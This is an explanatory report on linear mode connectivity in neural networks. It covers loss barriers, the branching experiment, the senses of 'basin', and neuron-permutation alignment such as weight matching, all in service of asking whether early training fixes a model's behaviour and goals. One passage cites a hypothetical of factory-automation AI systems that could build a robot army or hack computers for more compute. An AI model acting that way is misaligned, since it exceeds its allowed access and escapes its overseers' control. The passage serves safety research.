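# Does the loss basin a network trains into settle its behaviour and goals?

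## Weights, functions and the loss that training sees

A neural network is a mathematical function with many adjustable numbers, called weights and written θ. Training changes the weights little by little until the network's answers on a set of examples are mostly right. The weights start at random values and the examples arrive in a random order, so two runs of the same training procedure end with different weights. Around 2020, researchers found that the order of the examples stops mattering, in one geometric sense, surprisingly early in a run. This leaves open whether the order after that point still affects what the finished network does, or what it could be said to aim at.

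### What training adjusts and what it measures

A network that sorts photographs into categories takes in each picture as an array of numbers, multiplies and adds these with its weights over many layers, and outputs one score per category. ResNet-20, a small image classifier that comes up often in this report, has 274,000 weights; Inception-v3, a larger one, has 27.1 million. A network with D weights can be treated as a point in a D-dimensional weight space, and a training run as a series of such points. Yao, Zhang and Tian (2026) use this description in *Mode Connectivity Beyond Classifiers* and assign to each point the network's loss on a given dataset. The result can be pictured as a landscape in which the height of the ground is the loss.

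A network's function is the map from every possible input to the output its weights produce. For example, CIFAR-10, a standard set of colour photographs in ten categories, has 50,000 training images of 32 by 32 pixels. A classifier trained on it returns ten scores for any array of that size, whether it shows a frog, a chest X-ray or television static. The weights determine the scores for every such array, including those nobody has tested.

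The loss covers far less. For a single example, a penalty ℓ compares the network's output $f_\theta(x_i)$ with the correct label $y_i$ and comes out large when the network gave the correct label a low score. The loss is the average penalty over m examples:

$$L(\theta) = \frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m} \ell\big(f_\theta(x_i),\, y_i\big)$$

The training examples represent a distribution, a rule for how often each kind of input turns up, and a loss is always measured on a particular distribution. Engineers usually hold back a test set from the same source to check that the average loss stays low on examples the network did not train on. For classifiers, they also report the error, which is the share of examples the network gets wrong.

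Stochastic gradient descent (SGD) is the usual way of bringing the loss down. At each step the algorithm draws a small batch B of examples, computes the direction in weight space in which the loss on that batch rises fastest (the gradient), and moves the weights a little way in the opposite direction:

$$\theta_{s+1} = \theta_s - \eta\,\nabla L_B(\theta_s)$$

The learning rate η sets the length of each step. A typical ResNet-20 run takes 63,000 steps, each on a batch of 128 images, which amounts to about 160 passes (epochs) through the training images. The images come in random order, and many recipes also use augmentation, which alters each image at random, for instance by mirroring it. Each batch therefore moves the weights in a slightly different direction from the one the whole dataset would give. Researchers call this randomness SGD noise. Larger batches and smaller learning rates reduce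 it (*Linear Mode Connectivity under Data Shifts for Deep Ensembles of Image Classifiers*, 2025).

### The straight line between two networks

Suppose two runs of the same architecture end at the points $\theta_A$ and $\theta_B$. The linear path between them consists of the points

$$\theta(t) = (1-t)\,\theta_A + t\,\theta_B, \qquad 0 \le t \le 1.$$

This is the first network at t = 0 and the second at t = 1. Each value of t in between also gives a complete set of weights. Those weights define a network that no training run produced, but we can still run it on the test set.

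There is no general reason why these in-between networks should work, because averaging two networks' weights is different from averaging their answers. A toy network that multiplies its input by a and then by b shows the difference. With weights (1, 4) it multiplies by 4, and with weights (3, 2) it multiplies by 6. Averaging the two answers would give multiplication by 5, but the network with the midpoint weights (2, 3) multiplies by 6. With millions of weights in dozens of layers, such discrepancies can add up until the network halfway along does no better than guessing.

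The loss barrier measures how bad it gets. It is the largest rise of the loss on the linear path above the straight-line average of the losses at its two ends. Where the ends have nearly the same loss, this comes to

$$\max_{0 \le t \le 1} L(\theta(t)) - \tfrac{1}{2}\big(L(\theta_A) + L(\theta_B)\big).$$

*BUMP* (2026) still defines the barrier by this formula, and *Scaling Linear Mode Connectivity and Merging to Billion Parameter Pretrained Transformers* (2026) applies it to published vision and language models. Two networks have linear mode connectivity if the barrier between them is zero, within some tolerance ("mode" is an older word for a trained network with low loss). People often say that such networks share a basin, but they usually use that term too loosely.

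### The branching experiment

The idea that early training settles the basin goes back to *Linear Mode Connectivity and the Lottery Ticket Hypothesis* by Frankle, Dziugaite and colleagues (2019), which appeared at the International Conference on Machine Learning in 2020. In 2018, two groups had shown that curved paths of low loss connect networks trained from separate random starts, but that the straight lines between the same networks pass through regions of high loss. In 2019, Nagarajan and Kolter found one small case where loss stayed low along the straight line, using networks for handwritten digits that began from the same random weights and trained on different halves of the data. Frankle and colleagues asked when in training such a line first becomes possible. *Proving Linear Mode Connectivity of Neural Networks via Optimal Transport* (2023) credits them with naming "linear mode connectivity"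 and first recognising why it was important.

They give a network random weights, train it for k steps, copy it, and train both copies to the end. Both copies use the same architecture, dataset and learning-rate schedule; only the random order of the examples and the random augmentations differ. They then measure the classification error at 30 evenly spaced points on the line between the two finished networks. They define the barrier as the highest error on the line minus the mean error of the two ends, using error rather than the loss itself, and count anything under 2 percentage points as no barrier. They average over nine cases, from three random starts with three runs each, and repeat the procedure for many values of k.

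When the copies branched at k = 0, before any training, the error on the line rose to the level of random guessing for four of the five standard networks. For the fifth, LeNet, a small network for the handwritten digits of the MNIST dataset, it rose by less than a percentage point. As k grew, the barrier on test images shrank in every network and then disappeared. The table gives the points at which Frankle and colleagues found it gone, and each network's error at that point, before copying. ImageNet is a much larger collection of photographs than CIFAR-10.

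| Network and dataset | Weights | Length of training | Barrier gone if copied at | Test error at that point | Final test error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LeNet, MNIST | 266,000 | 24,000 steps | the start | – | 1.7% |
| ResNet-20, CIFAR-10 | 274,000 | 63,000 steps | step 2,000 (3%) | about 25% | 8.3% |
| VGG-16, CIFAR-10 | 14.7 million | 63,000 steps | step 1,000 (1.5%) | about 20% | 6.3% |
| ResNet-50, ImageNet | 25.5 million | 90 epochs | epoch 18 (20%) | 55% | 24% |
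| Inception-v3, ImageNet | 27.1 million | 171 epochs | epoch 28 (16%) | 33% | 22% |

"Early" here ranges from about the first hundredth of the run to the first fifth. It describes how long the network has trained more than how much it has learned. ResNet-20 at step 2,000 already classifies three in four test images correctly, where guessing would get one in ten. At that step its weights are still closer to their random starting values than to their final ones, as are VGG-16's at step 1,000. The two ImageNet networks, however, have covered most of the distance to their final weights by the time the barrier disappears.

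Summaries often omit that the ImageNet figures hold only for test images. On training images the barrier was slightly higher throughout, so for ResNet-50 it vanished later than epoch 18, and for Inception-v3 it did not vanish at any branching point tested. For the three smaller networks, the test and training measurements agreed.

Copies made late in training end up closer together, and at least in ResNet-20 and VGG-16 this is because of the state of the weights at step k, not because the copies have fewer steps left in which to drift apart. Frankle and colleagues tested this by giving every pair of copies a full-length run, with the learning-rate schedule reset to its beginning, however late they made the copies. The barriers were indistinguishable from those measured when later copies had shorter runs.

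The finished copies were nevertheless different networks. ResNet-20 copies that branched at step 2,000 ended up more than half as far apart as the network travels in all of training, and every network on the line between them reached full test accuracy. Frankle and colleagues also counted the test images that two copies of their MNIST and CIFAR-10 networks labelled differently. In the full networks, the count stayed roughly the same no matter when the copies branched, and the researchers saw no relationship between the count and the barrier.

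Later that year, Fort, Dziugaite and colleagues (2020) used the same design in *Deep learning versus kernel learning*, training ResNet-20 on CIFAR-10 and the hundred-category CIFAR-100. They found that the barrier was close to zero for copies made after two to five epochs. Unlike Frankle and colleagues, they also found that copies made later ended up agreeing more, though never completely. They scaled disagreement by the amount expected by chance from two classifiers with the same error rates, while Frankle and colleagues counted the images on which the copies disagreed. This may explain part of the difference.

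The timing result itself has held up in later work on image classifiers. *Entropic Confinement and Mode Connectivity in Overparameterized Neural Networks* (2025) reproduces it with ResNet-110, a deeper relative of ResNet-20, on CIFAR-100. *The Butterfly Effect* (2025) replaces the random ordering with a nudge to the weights of one copy at a chosen moment. This makes it possible to measure how large and how early a disturbance must be to send the copies to different basins.

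### From the basin to behaviour and goals

Frankle and colleagues were interested in pruning, which means removing most of a network's weights without losing accuracy, and their paper does not mention goals. Later writers describe the result in more suggestive terms. Fort and colleagues write about when a network's "basin fate" is "sealed". *Model Merging* (2026), a text on combining networks by averaging their weights, describes the experiment as revealing when the training trajectory "commits" to a minimum.

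It is easy to infer from this that early training fixes how a network will behave, and whatever goals lie behind the behaviour. The argument examined here is that early training fixes the basin in which the network will finish, and that networks in the same basin behave alike on unfamiliar inputs as well as familiar ones.

Parts of this idea have appeared in several places. Robert Kirk, in *Speculative inferences about path dependence in LLM supervised fine-tuning* (2023), a post on the forum LessWrong, takes a straight low-loss line between two models as a sign that they use similar mechanisms and will generalise in similar ways to inputs unlike their training data. He was writing about variation between fine-tuning runs of language models, and he labelled his conclusions speculative. *Path dependence in ML inductive biases* (2022), a post on the Alignment Forum, describes a possible world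 in which a model falls into one of a few distinct clusters early in training and stays there. It lists a system's goals among the things one would then want to check midway through training. The post is "mostly agnostic" on whether our world is like this. *Visible loss landscape basins don't correspond to distinct algorithms* argues against a picture of training that it says people often have, in which each basin contains one algorithm and a network changes its algorithm by moving into another basin.

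If the inference were sound, developers could examine a model partway through training, while it is still simple enough to study, and expect the findings to hold for the finished one. They would also know that they have to make corrections early. *Path dependence in ML inductive biases* gives the example of AI systems trained to automate a factory, which later become capable enough to build a robot army or break into other computers to get more computing power. Nobody has trained them on whether to do these things. People who worry about advanced AI worry mostly about situations like this, and would like to know in advance what the system will do.

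Work on AI alignment tries to make AI systems act as people intend, mostly by choosing the training data. As *You Are What You Eat* (2025) points out, the data determine only indirectly what forms inside the network. The loss barely reflects how a network handles off-distribution inputs, which are of a kind that never or almost never appears in the training distribution. Suppose one training example in a million shows a certain situation, and a network goes from handling it perfectly, with a penalty of 0, to handling it terribly, with a penalty of 10. The average loss rises by 0.00001, far less than it fluctuates from one batch to the next. If the situation never occurs in the data, the average does not change.

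## What "same basin" means and how it is measured

The loss barrier is calculated from average losses, so rare situations barely affect it either. It also captures only one of several meanings of "same basin". In one sense, nearly all trained networks lie in a single basin, while in another, a network passes through dozens of basins in one training run.

### Barriers along a line

Most experiments use the height of the barrier. Entezari, Sedghi and colleagues (2021), in *The Role of Permutation Invariance in Linear Mode Connectivity of Neural Networks*, define it for two networks as

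$$B(\theta_A,\theta_B)=\max_{0\le t\le 1}\Big[L(\theta(t))-\big((1-t)\,L(\theta_A)+t\,L(\theta_B)\big)\Big].$$

If B is about zero, they call the networks linearly connected and think of them as lying in the same basin. Below, "basin" has this meaning unless another sense is stated, and a group of networks shares a basin only if B is about zero for every pair in the group.

The formula above subtracts a value that changes evenly from one end's loss to the other's, while Frankle and colleagues subtracted the mean of the two ends. Suppose one network gets 5% of images wrong, another gets 25% wrong, and the error climbs evenly between them. Their formula gives a barrier of 10 percentage points (25 minus 15), and the formula above gives zero. *Going Beyond Linear Mode Connectivity* (2023) requires a nearly constant error along the line, so this pair would not count as connected under its definition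 either. The choice of formula rarely matters in practice, because the two ends usually have similar losses and the highest point usually lies near the middle, where the two formulas agree. Entezari and colleagues found that measuring only the midpoint changed their barriers by less than 0.0001, so they reported midpoint values.

Like copies that branch late enough, shallow and very wide networks (many neurons per layer) can share a basin in this sense, even when trained from separate random starts. Entezari and colleagues found that the barrier between such networks became small at large widths, and that it did so at smaller widths on easy digit datasets than on CIFAR. Adding layers raised the barrier quickly. For the deep VGG and ResNet classifiers, it stayed high at every width they tried, so two ordinary deep classifiers from separate starts count as being in different basins.

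### Bowls

A line is a very thin slice of a space with millions of dimensions. Juneja, Bansal and colleagues (2022), in *Linear Connectivity Reveals Generalization Strategies*, wanted a definition that covers a whole region. They studied copies of the language model BERT that Google's standard recipe had fine-tuned (trained further) for tasks such as judging whether one sentence follows from another. Their ε-convex basin is a convex set of weight settings, meaning that it contains the whole line between any two of its members. For any members $\theta_1,\dots,\theta_k$ and any shares $\alpha_i \ge 0$ that add up to 1, it must satisfy

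$$L\Big(\sum_i \alpha_i\theta_i\Big)\;\le\;\varepsilon+\sum_i \alpha_i L(\theta_i).$$

With ε = 0, this inequality is the standard definition of a convex function, a bowl with no bumps. A group of trained networks forms an ε-convex basin if the inequality holds for all networks made by averaging their parameters in any proportions.

Nobody can check all of those mixtures, so Juneja and colleagues compute a quantity for each pair, the convexity gap. It is the largest barrier between any two points on the line, not just between its ends:

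$$CG(\theta_A,\theta_B)=\max_{0\le s<u\le 1} B\big(\theta(s),\theta(u)\big).$$

The two measures can give different results when the loss dips between the ends, as it sometimes does on held-out data. For example, the loss might start at 0.50, fall to 0.40 a third of the way along, rise to 0.48 in the middle, fall to 0.40 again and return to 0.50. The barrier is zero because the loss never exceeds its value at the ends. But the convexity gap is at least 0.08, because the loss rises by that much between the two dips.

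Every pair of networks in an ε-convex basin has a convexity gap of at most ε, but small gaps between all the pairs don't guarantee that the networks share such a basin. Three networks can have low loss along all three sides of the triangle between them and higher loss in the middle. Juneja and colleagues plotted the loss on planes through three BERT copies and saw these central rises even when all three copies belonged to the same group, although the rises were smaller than when the copies came from different groups.

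The basins they use in practice are therefore looser than their definition. They use a clustering algorithm to group the networks so that convexity gaps are small within each group and large between groups, and some networks sit close to a boundary. Plain barrier heights gave weaker clusters. The ordinary distance between the weights behaved much like the convexity gap, so the clusters may partly reflect how far apart the networks' weights ended up.

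### Several networks at once

Lion, Noci and colleagues (2024), in *How Good is a Single Basin?*, needed a test for five networks together, because they were studying ensembles, groups of networks whose predictions one averages. They draw random shares $\lambda_1,\dots,\lambda_5$ that add up to 1, with every combination equally likely, and average the weights in those proportions. They then compare the test accuracy of the mixture with the same average of the members' accuracies:

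$$q_{\text{joint}}(\lambda)=\text{Acc}\Big(\sum_i\lambda_i\theta_i\Big)-\sum_i\lambda_i\,\text{Acc}(\theta_i).$$

They average this over many draws and call the networks jointly connected if the average isn't significantly below zero. This test could miss a narrow ridge of high loss, because it averages over a region, whereas a barrier is the worst value on a line.

For ResNet-20 copies that branched from one partly trained network, mixtures were on average 0.14 percentage points less accurate than the members on CIFAR-10 and 0.86 points more accurate on CIFAR-100. For five networks trained from separate random starts, mixtures were on average 72 points less accurate than the members on CIFAR-10. The members got about 93% of images right, so a typical mixture got about 21% right, compared with 10% for guessing.

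### Why connection doesn't chain

When a shared basin is defined by straight lines, A and B can each share a basin with C without sharing one with each other. Suppose the toy network that multiplies its input by a and then by b should multiply by 4, with loss (ab − 4)². The weights (1, 4), (2, 2) and (4, 1) all have zero loss. Halfway between (1, 4) and (2, 2), the network multiplies by 1.5 × 3 = 4.5, for a loss of 0.25, and the midpoint between (2, 2) and (4, 1) has the same loss. Halfway between (1, 4) and (4, 1), it multiplies by 2.5 × 2.5 = 6.25, for a loss of about 5. So with a tolerance of 0.3, (2, 2) shares a basin with each of the other two, but they don't share one with each other.

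Lion and colleagues ran into this with real networks. They took five ResNet-20s from separate starts, chose one as a reference, and aligned the neurons of the other four to it, which changes the weights but not the function. The alignment method comes from *Git Re-Basin* (2022), which used it to join pairs of large, separately trained ResNets without a barrier. Lion and colleagues report that the aligned networks were connected to the reference but not to one another. The average mixture of all five was still 26 points less accurate than its members on CIFAR-10. When they changed the procedure so that it aligned each network to all the others at once, the shortfall was still 15 points. On harder datasets alignment helped less:

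| Dataset | No alignment | Aligned to one reference | Aligned to all the others |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | −71.7 | −25.8 | −14.6 |
| CIFAR-100 | −68.2 | −44.9 | −41.0 |
| Tiny ImageNet | −53.8 | −46.3 | −44.5 |

(The figures are percentage points of test accuracy; Tiny ImageNet is a reduced version of ImageNet.)

Some of the 26-point shortfall may come from imperfect links to the reference rather than from the failure to chain. Lion and colleagues rely on *Git Re-Basin* for those links, and *Git Re-Basin* also notes that connectivity between thin networks "remains elusive".

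Sharma, Kwok and colleagues (2024), in *Simultaneous linear connectivity of neural networks modulo permutation*, test the chain with three networks. They align A and B to C, then measure the barrier between A and B. For both VGG-16 and ResNet-20, this barrier was much higher than when they aligned A and B directly. It shrank as they made the networks wider, and they conjecture that in very wide networks a single reordering of each network might connect them all. They also warn that their algorithms may have missed better reorderings, which is a good reason not to reject the conjecture. Even so, comparing every network with one reference isn't enough to show that they all share a basin. For five networks, researchers would have to test all ten lines between them, and even that would leave out mixtures of three or more.

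### Regions joined by curves

Chaining does work if the path may bend. In the toy example the curve ab = 4 runs from (1, 4) through (2, 2) to (4, 1), and the loss is zero all along it. On this view a basin is a connected piece of the low-loss region, which Yao and colleagues define as all weight settings whose loss on a stated dataset is at or below a chosen threshold. If one path leads from A to C and another from C to B, walking them in turn leads from A to B. As Draxler, Veschgini and colleagues (2018), in *Essentially No Barriers in Neural Network Energy Landscape*, point out, the highest loss on the way is then no more than the higher of the two peaks:

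$$L_{AB}\le\max\{L_{AC},\,L_{CB}\}.$$

Here each L is the lowest peak that any path between the two networks can achieve.

Such paths are easy to find. *Loss Surfaces, Mode Connectivity, and Fast Ensembling of DNNs* (Garipov, Izmailov and colleagues, 2018) joins two trained networks by two straight segments that meet at a bend, then trains the bend while keeping the networks fixed. Each training step picks a random position on the path, computes the gradient of the loss there, and moves the bend to lower the loss. For VGG-16 on CIFAR-10, test error on the straight line between two networks reached 90%, the level of random guessing, and for two kinds of ResNet it reached 80% and 66%. With a single trained bend, the error stayed nearly constant along the whole path. There are many such paths, and two runs on the same pair of VGG-16 networks put the bend in quite different places.

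Draxler and colleagues used a method from chemistry to find paths between trained networks. They placed a chain of intermediate networks between two trained ones, let the gradient move each intermediate network sideways but not along the chain, and added more wherever there was still a bump in the loss. They trained ten networks per architecture from separate random starts and checked that they differed. For the deep architectures, at most 70% of the images that one network misclassified were also misclassified by another. Along the paths between deep networks, test error rose by at most about half a percentage point on CIFAR-10 and 2.2 points on CIFAR-100.

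They suggest that spare neurons, which large networks have plenty of, make this possible. A network with two hidden neurons can compute whether exactly one of two inputs is on. Swapping the neurons gives an equivalent network, but every path between the two versions passes through networks that misclassify at least one example. Adding a third neuron allows a path without errors, because it can do one neuron's job while that neuron switches to the other's.

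Benton, Maddox and colleagues (2021), in *Loss Surface Simplexes for Mode Connecting Volumes and Fast Ensembling*, extended the work on curves to multi-dimensional regions of low loss that join many separately trained networks. Yao and colleagues found paths between two diffusion models, which generate images, and between two small models that match images to captions. None of this proves that all good solutions are connected, and earlier methods failed on some pairs. But a definition of "basin" that covers nearly every pair anyone has managed to join does little to distinguish networks. Networks joined in this way can still differ. Garipov and colleagues found that a network less than halfway along a curve already differed enough from the one at its start that combining their predictions helped as much as combining those of two separately trained networks.

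### Basins of attraction and basins of algorithms

In dynamical systems, a basin of attraction is a set of starting points that lead to the same end. For plain gradient descent, the basin of a solution is the set of all weight settings from which training converges to it. It can therefore include half-trained networks with a high loss.

It can also separate solutions that the other senses place in the same basin. In the toy example, gradient descent from (1, 1) changes both weights equally and, with small enough steps, ends at (2, 2). From (1, 4) it doesn't move, since the loss there is already zero. These two solutions therefore have different basins of attraction in the strict sense, even though they pass the straight-line test at a tolerance of 0.3 and a curve of zero loss joins them. People who say a basin "traps" a run usually mean attraction to a whole region. With SGD noise, the same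 starting weights can lead to different ends, so attraction is probabilistic and depends on the learning rate and batch size.

The branching experiment combines two senses of "same basin". It starts from a single partly trained network, as a test of basins of attraction would, but compares the finished copies by the loss barrier on the line between them.

Some forum writers define "basin" without referring to barriers. For them, two networks are in the same basin only if they run the same algorithm with the same intermediate steps, so adding or removing one small piece of internal machinery moves a network to another basin. By this definition, a network crosses dozens of basins during grokking, in which a small network first memorises its training examples and only much later begins to answer new ones correctly, even though its loss may appear on a plot to descend a single slope.

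This definition is coherent, but it makes "same basin, same algorithm" true by stipulation, and we can't apply it without already knowing which algorithm each network runs. Anyone who finds no loss barrier between two networks and concludes that they run the same algorithm has switched definitions, and needs evidence connecting the two.

| Sense | Condition | What it groups together | Does it chain? |
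|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | No barrier on the line between any two members | Copies that branched late enough; some very wide, shallow networks | No |
| ε-convex | No mixture's loss is more than ε above the average of its members' losses | Linearly connected networks with no hump between them | No |
| Joint | Random mixtures are about as accurate as their members | Copies that branched from one partly trained network | No |
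| Curved | Some path stays below a loss threshold | Nearly all pairs tried | Yes |
| Attraction | Training leads to the same solution or region | Starting weights, whatever their loss | Yes, without SGD noise |
| Algorithm | Same internal steps | Networks that run one algorithm | Yes |

### One pair, several verdicts

Even within the linear sense, two researchers can test the same pair of networks and disagree if they use different data. Frankle and colleagues' later Inception-v3 copies, for example, passed on test images but failed on training images. The contrast can be greater with unusual inputs. Juneja and colleagues took BERT copies that judge sentence pairs largely by the words they share, and measured their loss on HANS, a set of sentence pairs designed to defeat such shortcuts. On the line between two of these copies, the loss fell markedly towards the middle, so the networks there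 did better on HANS than either copy. A test on ordinary sentence pairs alone would not have shown this.

Loss can also rise by a large factor while error barely changes. A classifier's loss is usually the negative logarithm of the probability it gives to the correct label. If that probability drops from 99.9% to 60%, the loss rises from 0.001 to 0.51, but the network still picks the right label, so the error doesn't change. On the curved paths that Draxler and colleagues found between ResNet-56 networks on CIFAR-10, training loss peaked at 6.5 times its value at the ends, while test error rose only from 6.9% to 7.4%. The peak loss was still small, at 0.0141 compared with 0.0022 at the ends and 2.3 for an untrained network.

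Researchers also differ in how much of a rise they ignore. According to Sharma and colleagues, the threshold is typically the random error in estimating the loss. On 10,000 test images, an error rate of 8% has a standard error of about 0.3 percentage points. Frankle and colleagues allowed 2 points. Sharma and colleagues call networks "essentially" connected when alignment lowers the barrier from around 70% to between 3% and 8%, but these pairs would fail Frankle and colleagues' test.

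A report of "no barrier" therefore means that the average loss, or the error, on one dataset stayed within a set tolerance at the points checked along one line. The calculation doesn't compare the two networks' answers to the same input. Both could label 92% of the test images correctly, make their mistakes on different images, and still have no barrier between them.

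## The same function in different basins

Two networks can also give the same output for every input and still have a high barrier between them. Many different weight settings define the same function, and nothing makes two runs from separate random starts arrive at matching settings. Researchers have therefore looked for ways to rewrite one network in an equivalent form before measuring the barrier.

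### Reordering neurons

A hidden layer computes a list of numbers, one per neuron, and the next layer combines them. The order of the list is arbitrary. Suppose we swap two neurons and move all their connections with them. The next layer then adds up the same numbers in a different order and gets the same result. In matrix form, take a layer with weights $W_\ell$ and biases $b_\ell$ (constants that each neuron adds), followed by a layer with weights $W_{\ell+1}$. The function stays the same if we replace these with

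$$W'_\ell = P\,W_\ell,\qquad b'_\ell = P\,b_\ell,\qquad W'_{\ell+1} = W_{\ell+1}P^\top,$$

where P is a permutation matrix, a grid of zeros with a single 1 in each row and each column.

A layer of n neurons has n! = n × (n − 1) × … × 1 orderings. We can reorder each hidden layer independently, so two layers of three neurons have 6 × 6 = 36 orderings between them. *Git Re-Basin* gives about 10^3,498 orderings for a network with three hidden layers of 512 neurons and 10^55,109 for ResNet-50. Unless two neurons in a layer have identical connections, each ordering is a different point in weight space. All these permuted copies have the same loss on every dataset, make the same mistakes, and respond the same way to off-distribution inputs.

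### A barrier between two identical functions

The smallest useful example has two neurons. A ReLU neuron outputs its weighted input if that is positive and zero otherwise, so ReLU(z) = max(0, z). Give the two neurons input weights (1, −1) and output weights (1, −1). The network computes

$$f(x) = \text{ReLU}(x) - \text{ReLU}(-x) = x,$$

because the first neuron handles positive inputs and the second handles negative ones. Swapping the neurons gives input weights (−1, 1) and output weights (−1, 1), and the function is still f(x) = x.

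On the line between the two versions, both the input weights and the output weights are (c, −c), with c = 1 − 2t. The network there computes

$$f(x) = c\,\text{ReLU}(cx) - c\,\text{ReLU}(-cx) = c\cdot cx = (1-2t)^2x.$$

Now suppose the correct answer is x itself, the inputs follow a standard normal distribution (mean 0, variance 1), and the penalty is the squared error. The average of x² is then 1, so the loss is

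$$L(t) = \big(1-(1-2t)^2\big)^2.$$

| t | Input weights | Output weights | Function | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | (1, −1) | (1, −1) | x | 0 |
| 1/4 | (0.5, −0.5) | (0.5, −0.5) | 0.25x | 0.5625 |
| 1/2 | (0, 0) | (0, 0) | 0 | 1 |
| 3/4 | (−0.5, 0.5) | (−0.5, 0.5) | 0.25x | 0.5625 |
| 1 | (−1, 1) | (−1, 1) | x | 0 |

The barrier is 1, even though the two networks compute the same function. Halfway along the line between them, each neuron is the average of two neurons with opposite effects, which cancel out completely. If we swap the second network's neurons back before drawing the line, the two networks have the same weights and the barrier is zero.

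Rescaling weights, like reordering neurons, can leave a network's function unchanged. In the toy network that multiplies its input by a and then by b, the weights (1, 4) and (4, 1) both multiply by 4, yet the loss halfway between them was about 5. Similarly, doubling a ReLU neuron's input weights and bias while halving its output weights doesn't change the network's function. Entezari and colleagues set this rescaling aside because earlier work suggests that SGD tends to settle on balanced weights. SGD does not tend towards any particular ordering of a layer's neurons.

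### The permutation conjecture

Entezari and colleagues conjecture that, when networks are wide enough, we can reorder the neurons in most of the solutions SGD finds so that no loss barrier remains between any two of these solutions. If they are right, ordinary deep classifiers trained from separate starts appear to be in different basins only because their neurons are in different orders.

They proved a version of this for networks with one hidden layer and random, untrained weights. For such networks, some reordering very likely makes the output of a mixed network nearly equal to the mixture of the two networks' outputs. With h hidden neurons and d inputs, the discrepancy shrinks roughly as $h^{-1/(2d+4)}$. MNIST images have 784 pixels, so halving this bound would require multiplying the width by about 2^1,572. Zhan, Li and Wu (2025) obtained a far better rate in *Analyzing the Role of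 Permutation Invariance in Linear Mode Connectivity*, again for one hidden layer. They studied a "student" network that learns to reproduce the outputs of a fixed "teacher" network. As the student gets wider, the barrier that remains after alignment first falls, then rises, then falls again. Once the student is wide enough, the barrier shrinks in proportion to one over the square root of the width, so quadrupling the width halves the barrier.

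For deep networks, the evidence comes from experiments. Researchers can't try every ordering of the neurons, because even a single layer of 16 neurons has about 2 × 10^13 orderings. Entezari and colleagues instead took one trained network and made copies with the neurons shuffled at random. Any two of these copies share a basin after alignment, because they differ only in the order of their neurons. The team then compared the barriers between copies with the barriers between separately trained networks, using more than 3,000 trained networks in all. The two sets of barriers were very similar, and in shallow networks they changed in almost the same way with width and depth.

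This result agrees with the conjecture but is only weak evidence for it, because two sets of networks can have equally high barriers for different reasons. The evidence is weakest for VGG and ResNet, where both kinds of barrier were already near their maximum.

They also searched for good orderings with simulated annealing, which tries random changes and keeps those that help. The search lowered the barrier substantially, sometimes to zero, for pairs of shallow networks on easy datasets. It did not lower the barrier for VGG or ResNet, but it also failed on shuffled copies of a single VGG or ResNet, where an ordering that removes the barrier certainly exists.

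### Weight matching, step by step

*Git Re-Basin* introduced better search methods. The fastest of them, weight matching, looks only at the weights and needs no data. If a neuron in network A has nearly the same incoming weights as a neuron in network B, the two respond to nearly the same feature, so it makes sense to pair them. Weight matching extends this to the whole network by looking for the reordering π of B that brings its weights as close as possible to A's:

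$$\min_\pi \,\lVert \theta_A - \pi(\theta_B)\rVert^2.$$

With two or more hidden layers, this problem is NP-hard, which means that nobody knows an efficient way to solve it exactly. The best ordering of each layer depends on the ordering of the layers next to it. The algorithm gets around this by improving one layer at a time:

1. Start with all of B's hidden layers in their original order.
2. Choose a hidden layer ℓ and hold the order of the other layers fixed.
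3. Score every pairing of a neuron from A with a neuron from B. Multiply their incoming weights term by term and add up the products, do the same with their outgoing weights, and add the two sums. The scores form the matrix
$$S_\ell = W^{A}_\ell P_{\ell-1}(W^{B}_\ell)^\top + (W^{A}_{\ell+1})^\top P_{\ell+1}W^{B}_{\ell+1},$$
where $P_{\ell-1}$ and $P_{\ell+1}$ are the current orderings of the neighbouring layers.
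4. Find the one-to-one pairing with the highest total score, which standard algorithms can do quickly and exactly, and reorder B's layer to match.
5. Move on to another layer. Keep going through all the layers, in random order, until a full pass changes nothing.

In the two-neuron example, A's first neuron has weights (1 in, 1 out) and B's first neuron has (−1 in, −1 out), so this pair scores −1 − 1 = −2. A's first neuron and B's second score 1 + 1 = 2. Keeping the original order gives a total of −4 and swapping B's neurons gives 4, so the algorithm swaps them and the barrier disappears.

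In larger networks the algorithm always stops, but it can miss the best ordering if no change to a single layer would improve the one it has reached. It usually takes between a few seconds and a few minutes. *Git Re-Basin* compares it with two other methods. The first, activation matching, pairs neurons whose outputs on the training data are most alike. The second learns an ordering by lowering the loss of the network halfway along the line. The second method gave the lowest barriers of the three, but only by a small margin, and it needs far more computation.

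### How well alignment works

In *Git Re-Basin*, all three methods removed the barrier between separately trained networks on MNIST. On CIFAR-10, ResNet-20 and VGG-16 at their standard widths still had a barrier after weight matching, but it shrank as the networks were made wider and reached zero for large ResNets. On ImageNet, alignment reduced the barrier by 67%. The paper suggests that a network needs enough capacity for the complexity of its data, and that wider networks might remove the remaining barrier on ImageNet too.

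*REPAIR* (2022) found that the neurons of an averaged network vary less from one input to the next than those of the original networks, and become nearly constant in the deepest layers. The midpoint of the two-neuron example is an extreme case, since its output is zero for every input. This loss of variation causes part of the barrier that remains after alignment. To correct it, *REPAIR* resets the averaged network's normalisation statistics, the values many networks use to rescale their neurons' outputs. But the reset changes the averaged network, so a pair that needs it does not strictly share a basin in the linear sense.

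Alignment can also help when the networks were trained on different data. *Git Re-Basin* trained two ResNet-20s on different parts of CIFAR-100. One got 20% of the examples from the first fifty categories and 80% of those from the other fifty, and the other got the reverse. After weight matching, a mixture of their weights had a lower test loss on all 100 categories than either network alone, although it was not more accurate.

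Ito, Yamada and Kumagai (2024), in *Analysis of Linear Mode Connectivity via Permutation-Based Weight Matching*, found that matching does not work by moving two networks too close together for a barrier to form on the line between them. They measured how much weight matching shortened the distance between the networks. They also used the slope and curvature of the loss at the two ends to predict the barrier, which should work if the networks are close. The table gives their averages over five pairs, with barriers measured at the midpoint in units of loss. An "MLP" is a plain network in which every neuron connects to every neuron in the next layer, and Fashion-MNIST is a set of small pictures of clothing.

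| Network and dataset | Reduction in distance | Barrier after matching | Predicted barrier |
|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-11, CIFAR-10 | 6.6% | 0.04 | 2.96 |
| ResNet-20, CIFAR-10 | 7.0% | 0.17 | 7.52 |
| MLP, Fashion-MNIST | 17.9% | −0.18 | 0.93 |
| MLP, MNIST | 20.3% | −0.03 | 0.04 |

(A negative barrier means that the mixed network has a lower loss than the average of the two ends.)

If two networks differed only in the order of their neurons, the right reordering would reduce the distance between them to zero. The reorderings found here left at least about 80% of that distance. So unless the search missed a far better ordering, separately trained networks are not reordered copies of each other, even when alignment puts them in the same basin.

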